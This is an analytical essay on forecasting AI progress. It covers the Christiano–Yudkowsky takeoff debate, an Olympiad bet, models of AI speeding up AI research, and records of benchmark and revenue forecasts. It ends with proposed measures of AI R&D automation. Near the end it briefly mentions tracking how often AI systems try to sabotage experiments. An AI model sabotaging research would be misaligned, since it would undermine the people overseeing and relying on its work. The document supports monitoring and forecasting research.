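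Events since 2021 fit Christiano's account better so far. AI systems that help with research arrived before any that could replace a research staff, and companies invested heavily in them. METR measured a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic. These events don't rule out a later threshold, because Yudkowsky also expects weak precursors. But a theory that allows almost any curve before the threshold is of little use for a quarterly forecast, and Christiano complained in 2021 that he could get few short-term predictions from Yudkowsky.

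### Forecasts of Olympiad gold

One exception was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems, each worth 7 points. Epoch AI explains that about the top 8% win gold. Gold required full marks on five problems in seven of ten recent contests, and on four problems in the other three.

In November 2021, Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

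He also agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit. Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%, so an observer who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome is slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced, two days apart, that experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both scored 35 out of 42. Each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rules. So the 8% event happened that year, but the 4% event did not. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved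 to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought gold unlikely, and one result is weak evidence about their wider theories. Christiano had warned that the question was a poor test of whether progress is continuous, because researchers had invested little in automated proofs and there was hardly a trend to extend. The training method is more relevant. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company had not used a narrow, task-specific method. If so, a broad training method had produced an ability that Christiano expected to be very hard for machines.

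### When AI speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that past rates of progress reflect how fast humans do research, and would no longer apply if AI did that research faster or better. Christiano agrees that this feedback could lead to runaway growth but expects the change to start gradually.

In a simple model of this feedback, a capability index takes 12 months to rise by its first 15 points. Every 15-point step makes research f times faster and the next step h times harder. Here h includes only the difficulty that extra staff and computing power do not offset. Each step then takes h/f times as long as the one before.

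| Speed-up and difficulty | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1.5, h = 1 | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months | Total time tends to 36 months |
| f = 1.5, h = 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | The trend stays straight |
| f = 1.5, h = 1.8 | 12 months | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 20.7 months | Progress slows |

AI makes research faster in every row, but progress accelerates only if f is greater than h. In the top row, an unlimited number of steps would fit into three years. That limit is very sensitive to the assumptions. Raising h from 1 to 1.4 extends it to 15 years.

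The start of the acceleration would be hard to detect. During the second step, the faster path gains about 5.6 points a quarter, compared with 3.75 on the old trend. The extra 1.9 points are close to the typical error of a single ECI reading, so it would take about nine months of quarterly readings for the change to become statistically significant. The second step takes only eight months, so the third would already have begun.

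*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. An AI system can pass this point before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid below 1, for example because a company has hired many more researchers.

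No laboratory could complete an unlimited number of steps in 36 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time taken by each feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing take at least three months per step, the top row would settle at 15 points every three months, four times the original pace. At about 5 points per doubling, METR's time horizon would still double every month. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, which it says others have neglected.

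### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, that requires

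return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a laboratory can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year, which makes the return 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 (one natural-log unit). The feedback therefore reaches the threshold if each additional ECI point increases research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

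The researchers estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is what 9% growth per point gives when compounded over 16 points. The researchers think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the actual increase per point was probably below 9%.

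The result can also be stated in terms of f and h. If training compute is fixed, a gain of 15 points requires about ten times the algorithmic efficiency, and the model implies that the next step needs ten times the research effort. At 9% per point, AI supplies only about 3.7 times the effort, so if the speed of research is proportional to effort, the next step takes 2.7 times as long. The difficulty is much greater than in the table because no new staff or chips offset it. Actual progress has not slowed like this because companies have kept adding both.

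The 9% return is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return has been increasing, so it may now be closer to the threshold or even above it. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those points would have been about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. One estimate they cite has efficiency growing tenfold a year. With the other figures unchanged, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual return. But tenfold growth fits poorly with the rest of the model. Combined with the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies that the ECI should have risen by about 25 points a year. Threefold growth in efficiency implies about 17, and the observed rise was 15.

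In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI may also be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training uses 50 units of compute for process A and 50 for process B, and AI can improve only B. Making B ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, which raises overall efficiency by 82%. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%. Someone who extrapolated from the first gain would badly overestimate the second.

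The feedback only requires AI to improve at the abilities that help with AI research, such as programming and optimisation. These could accelerate while performance in work that is harder to check stayed on its old trend. The researchers consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. The ECI might then rise sharply without a similar change in most jobs. A narrow system could still discover a method that helps AI learn from much less data, which might spread the gains to other fields.

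Money creates another loop, because better models earn revenue that pays for the chips and data used to improve them further. This loop already operates inside AI companies, but it can meet obstacles outside them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The case for a plateau

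Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out that accelerating growth is always only one part of an S-curve, since growth must slow as it approaches some limit. The dispute is therefore about how far away the limit is, which can't be determined from early data. When an S-shaped logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential curve that matched its start is only 11% higher. The difference grows to 33% at a quarter of the ceiling and 100% at half. The uncertainty in METR's recent time horizons is far greater than 11%, so we couldn't detect a ceiling ten times the current level from them.

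*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that the limit may be close. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes stops accelerating, was June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error for a model with a three-hour horizon counts far more than a 100% error for a model with a horizon of a few seconds, so the last few models largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues also measured the errors only on the data they had used to fit the curves, not on later results.

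Their more detailed model treats capability as a product:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

In Ge and colleagues' model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and reasoning counts only for models trained to use it. They estimate that the inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off as the gains from larger models and more data were fading. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. The trend needs another breakthrough as important as reasoning to continue, and they leave open whether to expect one.

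Later models have exceeded the single S-curve. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, two months after the curve's inflection point, with a horizon of about three hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so under this curve later models should have levelled off below six hours. The estimates of about 12 hours in February 2026 and 17 in April are uncertain and come from a newer set of tasks, but together they make a ceiling of six hours very unlikely.

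The two-part model is harder to test because it makes nearly the same forecast as METR's original exponential curve until early July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours would give about 5.4 hours in February 2026 and 6.6 in April, so both forecasts were probably too low. The two forecasts diverge only after July, when METR's tasks could no longer measure the frontier reliably. Anthropic's index shows no sign of a plateau up to October, which is evidence against a limit in mid-2026, but we can't infer from it whether the methods behind the recent gains will keep working for another year.

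Breakthroughs may also be more common than the argument suggests. Chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-curves. Each technique worked for a while, and then engineers had to find another. A long record of replacements makes another one more likely, but it does not guarantee that it will arrive before the current technique runs out.

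### A different kind of system

The trend might also continue for today's systems but be of little use for predicting those that eventually matter most. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little from text about how the physical world works. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions, and then use those predictions to plan.

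Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a more abrupt change. He thinks much of the human brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has reproduced. In his view, language models get much of their ability from imitating human writing, while people can work out a new field for themselves. A small group that found the missing algorithm might therefore need little further research to turn an unimpressive prototype into a superhuman system. LeCun shares his doubts about language models but expects their successors to develop gradually.

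Such a system could escape notice. Suppose the frontier is at 170 points and rises by 15 a year, while a new design starts at 80 points and gains 60 a year. The frontier includes only the best score, so it looks normal for two years, until the new design overtakes the old one at 200 points. After that, the frontier rises four times as fast.

In this example, a forecaster who tracked the new design separately would have two years' warning. Christiano expects something like this in any important field, because a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts investors well before it catches up. If the new design gained 360 points a year, as Byrnes's argument might suggest, it would overtake the old one after about three months. If a company kept it secret during that time, outsiders would have no warning.

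Systems built on language models have learned to play the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. This weakens critics' claim that such systems can only repeat what they have read, although it does not show that they can learn a whole profession from experience. Companies can also add new methods to existing models, as they did with reasoning, so an important discovery might steepen the present trend instead of starting a new one. Today's models may help to make such a discovery if they are useful enough in research.

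## How accurate have short-range forecasts been?

Many forecasts made a few months to two years ahead can already be checked against results, although nobody can yet say who is right about thresholds, feedback and plateaus. Most of these forecasts concern benchmark scores, which forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated.

### The MATH contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of math contest problems. According to AI Digest, forecasters competing for thousands of dollars in prizes predicted a best score on MATH of 13% for 2022 and 21% for 2023. The actual best scores were about 50% and 70%.

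Google's Minerva, a model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, accounted for most of the first miss by raising the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. The contest's website, Hypermind, also limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But a contestant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) thought the MATH result would very likely have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit.

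Steinhardt had underestimated progress too, so in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had slightly overestimated progress. The result on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell at the 66th, meaning he had underestimated it. He judged that the forecasting platform Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. The Hypermind forecasters had a month more information than Steinhardt or Metaculus, yet the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

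A separate tournament in 2022 compared AI experts with "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 95th percentile of only 55% for the 2024 MATH score, which AI had passed by June 2023. Some of them may have answered before they heard of Minerva, and the group raised its forecasts in the second round. Steinhardt ranked the experts higher, but he judged both groups against a later Metaculus forecast because the 2024 results did not exist yet.

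The recorded MATH score also depended on the forecasting question's rules. One method would have added about 10 points in 2023, but it used training data that the rules excluded. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% soon after the deadline, but the rules did not allow calculators. A forecast of 80% could therefore have been 10 points too high or nearly right, depending on which results counted.

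### People and curves on the same benchmarks

Two groups forecast results on some of the same benchmarks for the end of 2025, so their methods can be compared directly. In an AI Digest survey that closed in January 2025, 421 people gave their own predictions. A month later, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gave forecasts from fitted curves.

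The researchers began with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of frontier models by release date and extended it to January 2026. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

Before making their real forecast, the researchers tested six forecasting methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting a score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the release date to predict an Elo rating, then converting that rating into a score, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using a combined score from several benchmarks instead of Elo reduced it to 8.2. The researchers chose Elo for the real forecast because ratings were available for almost every frontier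 model. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about accuracy over a year.

The next table compares the two sets of forecasts with the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The curve forecasts for the first two benchmarks assume the best public harnesses. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, human experts score 1.

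| Benchmark | Best score before the forecast | Survey median | Curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey and the curve produced nearly the same forecast and erred in the same direction. On RE-Bench the survey was much closer, although that result covers only five of the seven problems. The curve was based on scores that METR had obtained with little effort to get the best out of the models. It also left out reasoning models, an omission that Pimpale and colleagues had warned could make their forecasts too low. Survey respondents could allow for these new models.

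The SWE-bench forecast looks better than it was because the score was already high at the start. The survey median implied a gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9. The many models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. On Cybench, some respondents seem to have ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores.

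Forecasts of the best FrontierMath score became more accurate after news of a jump, though people gave the news slightly too much weight. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering the survey, and the best score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

The respondents were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology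 as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made predictions on many subjects as part of a story about how AI might develop. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland said the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also said that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but that working out a specific possibility is useful.

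The group's first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared actual progress with the progress the scenario predicted by the same date. It concluded in February that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. According to a comment at Second Thoughts, the group's combined score of 80% for revenue and valuation is an average of these opposite results.

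The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The group averaged by category, which gave 58–66%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and it did not want those to dominate. Treating all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon is 66% against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and 104% against the corrected curve, which rises more slowly.

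In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the group had stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss. Some of the scenario's other predictions were wrong. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the group thinks the real lead was two months at most. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, and the group has seen no sign of that.

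### Forecasts that keep moving

The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that some newspapers misreported the 2025 change by comparing the most likely date in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The two can differ by years even within one forecast. If someone thinks 2027 is the most likely year but allows for delays lasting decades, their median may be 2030 or later.

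*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, estimated when an automated coder would arrive by separately extending three trends: time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. Lifland also wrote that his earlier median of 2030 for a slightly stronger milestone now looked better than their old model's December 2028.

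In February, Lifland and colleagues judged AI's contribution to research to be behind the scenario in *AI 2027*. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led them to expect fully automated AI research in 2027, and they calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The agreement between the three methods in August was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed. All three relied on data from the same few companies and on the forecasters' own guesses about current growth rates.

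In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He gives the 2027 date a probability somewhat below 50%. If people can predict which way a forecast will move, it isn't using all the available evidence. But a large revision can also be the right response to surprising data, and no result yet shows which this was.

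Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, now expect "weakly general AI" later than they did before. That is a different milestone, so both groups could be right. Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to score those dates properly.

### Which methods did better?

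The next table adds forecasts from outside the five benchmarks of 2025. Two come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public statements, and the last comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts.

| Forecaster | Method | Made | For | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Prize contest | 2021 | June 2022 | 13% on MATH | 50% |
| Hypermind | Prize contest | 2021 | June 2023 | 21% on MATH | 70% |
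| Elon Musk | Public statement | 2024 | 2025 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | Judged mostly false |
| Aidan McLau | Public statement | 2024 | 2025 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | Did not happen |
| AI Digest respondents | Survey | January 2025 | End of 2025 | $16 billion revenue for three companies | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Scenario | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% |
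| *AI 2027* | Scenario | April 2025 | Late 2025 | $18 billion revenue for OpenAI | About $20 billion |
| Expert panel | Survey | 2026 | End of 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The panel's median forecast implied that the time horizon would rise by only 10% after May 8. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, that rise would take about 17 days, and the horizon would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year if the trend continued. METR's chart already shows 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts may have distrusted the trend or expected METR to run out of tasks.

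No method has a clear lead. Fitted curves did about as well as people on two benchmarks and worse on a third. The scenario predicted more revenue for OpenAI alone than the survey's median for three companies together. The scenario was much closer to the actual revenue, but it was published three months later, when newer figures were available. Metaculus did well on two questions in 2023. Bold public statements did worst in this table, though reviewers are more likely to remember an extreme claim than a cautious one. Another such claim, Anthropic's, is still open, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that it will be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027.

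Tests on past data suggest that averages are easier to forecast than particular abilities. Pimpale and colleagues cite a study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, in which training compute predicted overall performance but not performance on individual tasks. Epoch AI's hold-out tests also suggest that smooth measures are easier to forecast, provided the fitted curve allows the rate of progress to change.

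Live forecasts haven't confirmed it. The expert panel's forecast of the time horizon, which summarises performance on many tasks, was too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the 50% horizon seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Forecasts of specific abilities have missed in both directions, since AI won Olympiad gold when Christiano thought it unlikely, but did not solve the Millennium problem that McLau predicted it would. Such forecasts can also be hard to judge. The same January forecasts said that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer their author thought this forecast had proved wrong, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous.

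### Did the stated ranges contain the result?

Some respondents to the 2025 survey gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, the result fell within 87% of the ranges for each of RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average was 81%, very close to the 80% intended. For revenue, it was only 58%.

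That average is less reassuring than it looks, because each benchmark has only one result, so hundreds of people can be right or wrong together. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have thought harder about the question. A range can also contain the result but be too wide to be useful. Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033 for when AI would reach the human standard on RE-Bench. AI reached it by the end of 2025, which was inside the interval but a year before their central estimate.

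The survey's respondents do not represent AI researchers or forecasters in general. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, so long-run views did little to predict one-year accuracy. The five benchmarks are also not independent tests, because strong progress in reasoning models during a year raises all the scores together.

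## How can a forecast allow for jumps?

To allow for jumps, a forecaster has to estimate how often they happen and how large they are. General-purpose AI has only a few years of comparable measurements, so a forecaster can start with the record of older technologies.

### How often have other technologies jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record rises by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it counts as a 95-year jump. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new record a surprise. AI Impacts (2019) does not count a record that stalls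 for a century and then catches up all at once.

The study's 38 trends cover 21 areas, such as bridge spans, ship sizes and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 of the 38 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons caused one of these. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but such jumps made up 14% of all progress.

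These rates do not apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for likely jumps. It treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends, but it studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years, 68 were not robust, often because the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to show a clear trend.

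The size of the jumps is the bigger problem for a quarterly forecast. At 15 points a year, ten years of progress on the ECI would be 150 points. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, so it would not count as even a moderate jump. The 0.1% rate is therefore almost no help in estimating how often AI gains an extra five points.

The study is more useful for showing which kinds of trends jump. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that came close to measuring how well a product served its main purpose had a large jump. If AI is similar, a broad index such as the ECI should jump less than a single benchmark, and so far it has.

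Jumps also tended to come with a new rate of growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years' progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in growth rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise the forecast for later growth too.

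### A simple model of growth with jumps

Suppose an index grows by 2.5 points in an ordinary quarter, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Jumps come at random, once a year on average, and each adds 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. These numbers are illustrative. The expected gain is

2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.75 points a quarter, or 15 points a year

The chance of a quarter without a jump is e^(−0.25), or 78%. These quarters average 2.5 points, or 10 points a year, so a forecaster who extrapolated from them would underestimate long-run growth by a third. A forecaster who predicted the true average of 3.75 points every quarter would still be too high in 63% of quarters and far too low in a few.

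The variance of one quarter's gain adds the ordinary variation to the effect of the jumps:

1.5² + 0.25 × (5² + 2²) = 9.5

The quarterly standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 3.1 points, or 82% of the expected growth. Jumps cause about 75% of the variance. Over a year the standard deviation is 6.2 points, which is only 41% of the expected growth because good and bad quarters partly cancel out. The table shows how much the years can differ.

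| Jumps in the year | Probability | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 10 points |
| One | 37% | 15 points |
| Two | 18% | 20 points |
| Three or more | 8% | 26 points |

If one year had no jumps and the next had two, an analyst comparing them would find that the pace had doubled, even though nothing in the model had changed.

Jump rates are hard to estimate from so few events. If a forecaster has seen three jumps in three years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 a year. With the other numbers unchanged, long-run growth could be anywhere from 11 to 25 points a year. The model also treats jumps as independent, but one new training method may lead to several. In the seven quarters to June 2026, the real ECI was steadier than this example, with a standard deviation in its gains of only 1.4 points. Compared with the model, a broad index probably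 has faster ordinary growth and fewer or smaller jumps.

### Methods for irregular growth

A forecaster can average over several curve shapes when the data do not clearly favour one. In Epoch AI's tests, for instance, more than one accelerating curve remained plausible. If a straight line predicts 30 points over two years and a quadratic curve predicts 40.5, weighting them equally gives a forecast of about 35. The forecast's range should include both 30 and 40.5, since neither curve predicts 35.

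The choice of curves can matter a great deal. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fitted the warships better. But the hyperbola also predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, whereas apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. Averaging smooth curves also produces no jumps, so the forecaster has to add them separately, as in the model above.

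A regime-change model allows for a lasting switch to a new pace. Suppose a forecaster expects gains of 3.75 points a quarter but gives a 5% chance that the pace has just doubled to 7.5. Quarterly gains vary around either figure with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the next gain is 7.5 points, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a doubling only to 10%. After two such quarters it is 20%, after three 35%, and after four 55%. The forecast therefore rises gradually instead of doubling after one good quarter. The result depends heavily on the initial 5% and the assumed new pace, and both are hard to estimate because AI's history contains at most two such changes.

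Forecasts can also depend on a stated condition, such as the amount of training compute or the arrival of a new training method. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of an important new method within a year, and expects an index to gain 25 points with it and 12 without it, or about 16 overall. If no new method appears and the index gains 12 points, the overall forecast was too high but the conditional one was right. Separating the forecasts this way makes it easier to find out which assumption failed. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because they can show decision-makers how different investments or policies might change the outcome.

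A conditional forecast leaves open when the condition will be met, and analysts may not have the data to estimate the condition's effect. In Costa's sample, only a few models have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and all of them are closed. An analyst who used only those models would be studying a small group whose membership depends on what companies tend to disclose.

Tracking several different indicators can reveal a jump before it reaches the main trend. For example, until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by aircraft, at a few hundred knots. The first intercontinental missile travelled at about 10,000 knots. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to get across. Grace points out that someone who had followed rockets separately could have predicted that the speed would jump once rockets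 had the range to cross. In AI, the equivalent of rockets might be a method that still scores badly overall but is improving quickly.

Adding indicators helps less if they share a source, as most of the measurements in Costa's audit do. It also brings more false alarms. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Requiring two alarms in the same quarter lowers this to 9%, but may delay the response to a real change.

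Forecasters can also set thresholds for a review in advance, so that nobody can explain away an awkward result. In the growth-plus-jumps model, a threshold of 7.5 points in a quarter, twice the average gain, would trigger a review in 12% of quarters even with no lasting change of pace, or about once every two years. Requiring a gain of 30 points over a year would reduce false alarms to 2% of years, but a real doubling of pace could then go unnoticed for a year. The quarterly rule makes sense if a review takes little work, and the yearly rule if crossing the threshold has serious consequences. Neither rule would detect a change that the chosen index does not measure.

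Sarma and colleagues suggest revising the assumptions behind long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Checking the second condition requires data from inside the laboratories.

### Earlier warning from inside the laboratories

A company can test a model months before the public can. If its models are improving by 29 points a year, as METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, a three-month delay hides about 7 points of progress from the public. The lead may be much smaller, as it was for two of the models METR studied, but a company's internal data also cover models it never releases.

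Research data can give still earlier warning. If AI speeds up experimental work, the number of experiments rises at once, but the better model that results may take months to train. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this effect. It describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, but this does not show whether anyone's research went faster.

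*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking the change. Some concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments and how many defects their work contains. The table lists five that bear more directly on the pace of research, with a reason for caution about each.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Reason for caution |
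|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed test score | It falls faster than before | The best achievable score may not be rising |
| Researchers' use of time | They write less code and direct AI more | Company priorities may have changed |
| Division of compute between activities | More goes to running AI models internally | Each task may simply use more compute |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | Chips may have become more expensive |
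| Number of researchers | It falls | It can rise until AI can do nearly every task |

Chan and colleagues also propose regular staff surveys, which are cheap but subjective. Surveys can miss even the complete automation of a task, because researchers may stop counting it as part of their job once AI does all of it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures. Some of these would reveal a company's strategy, so they want governments to develop confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures voluntarily if their competitors don't.

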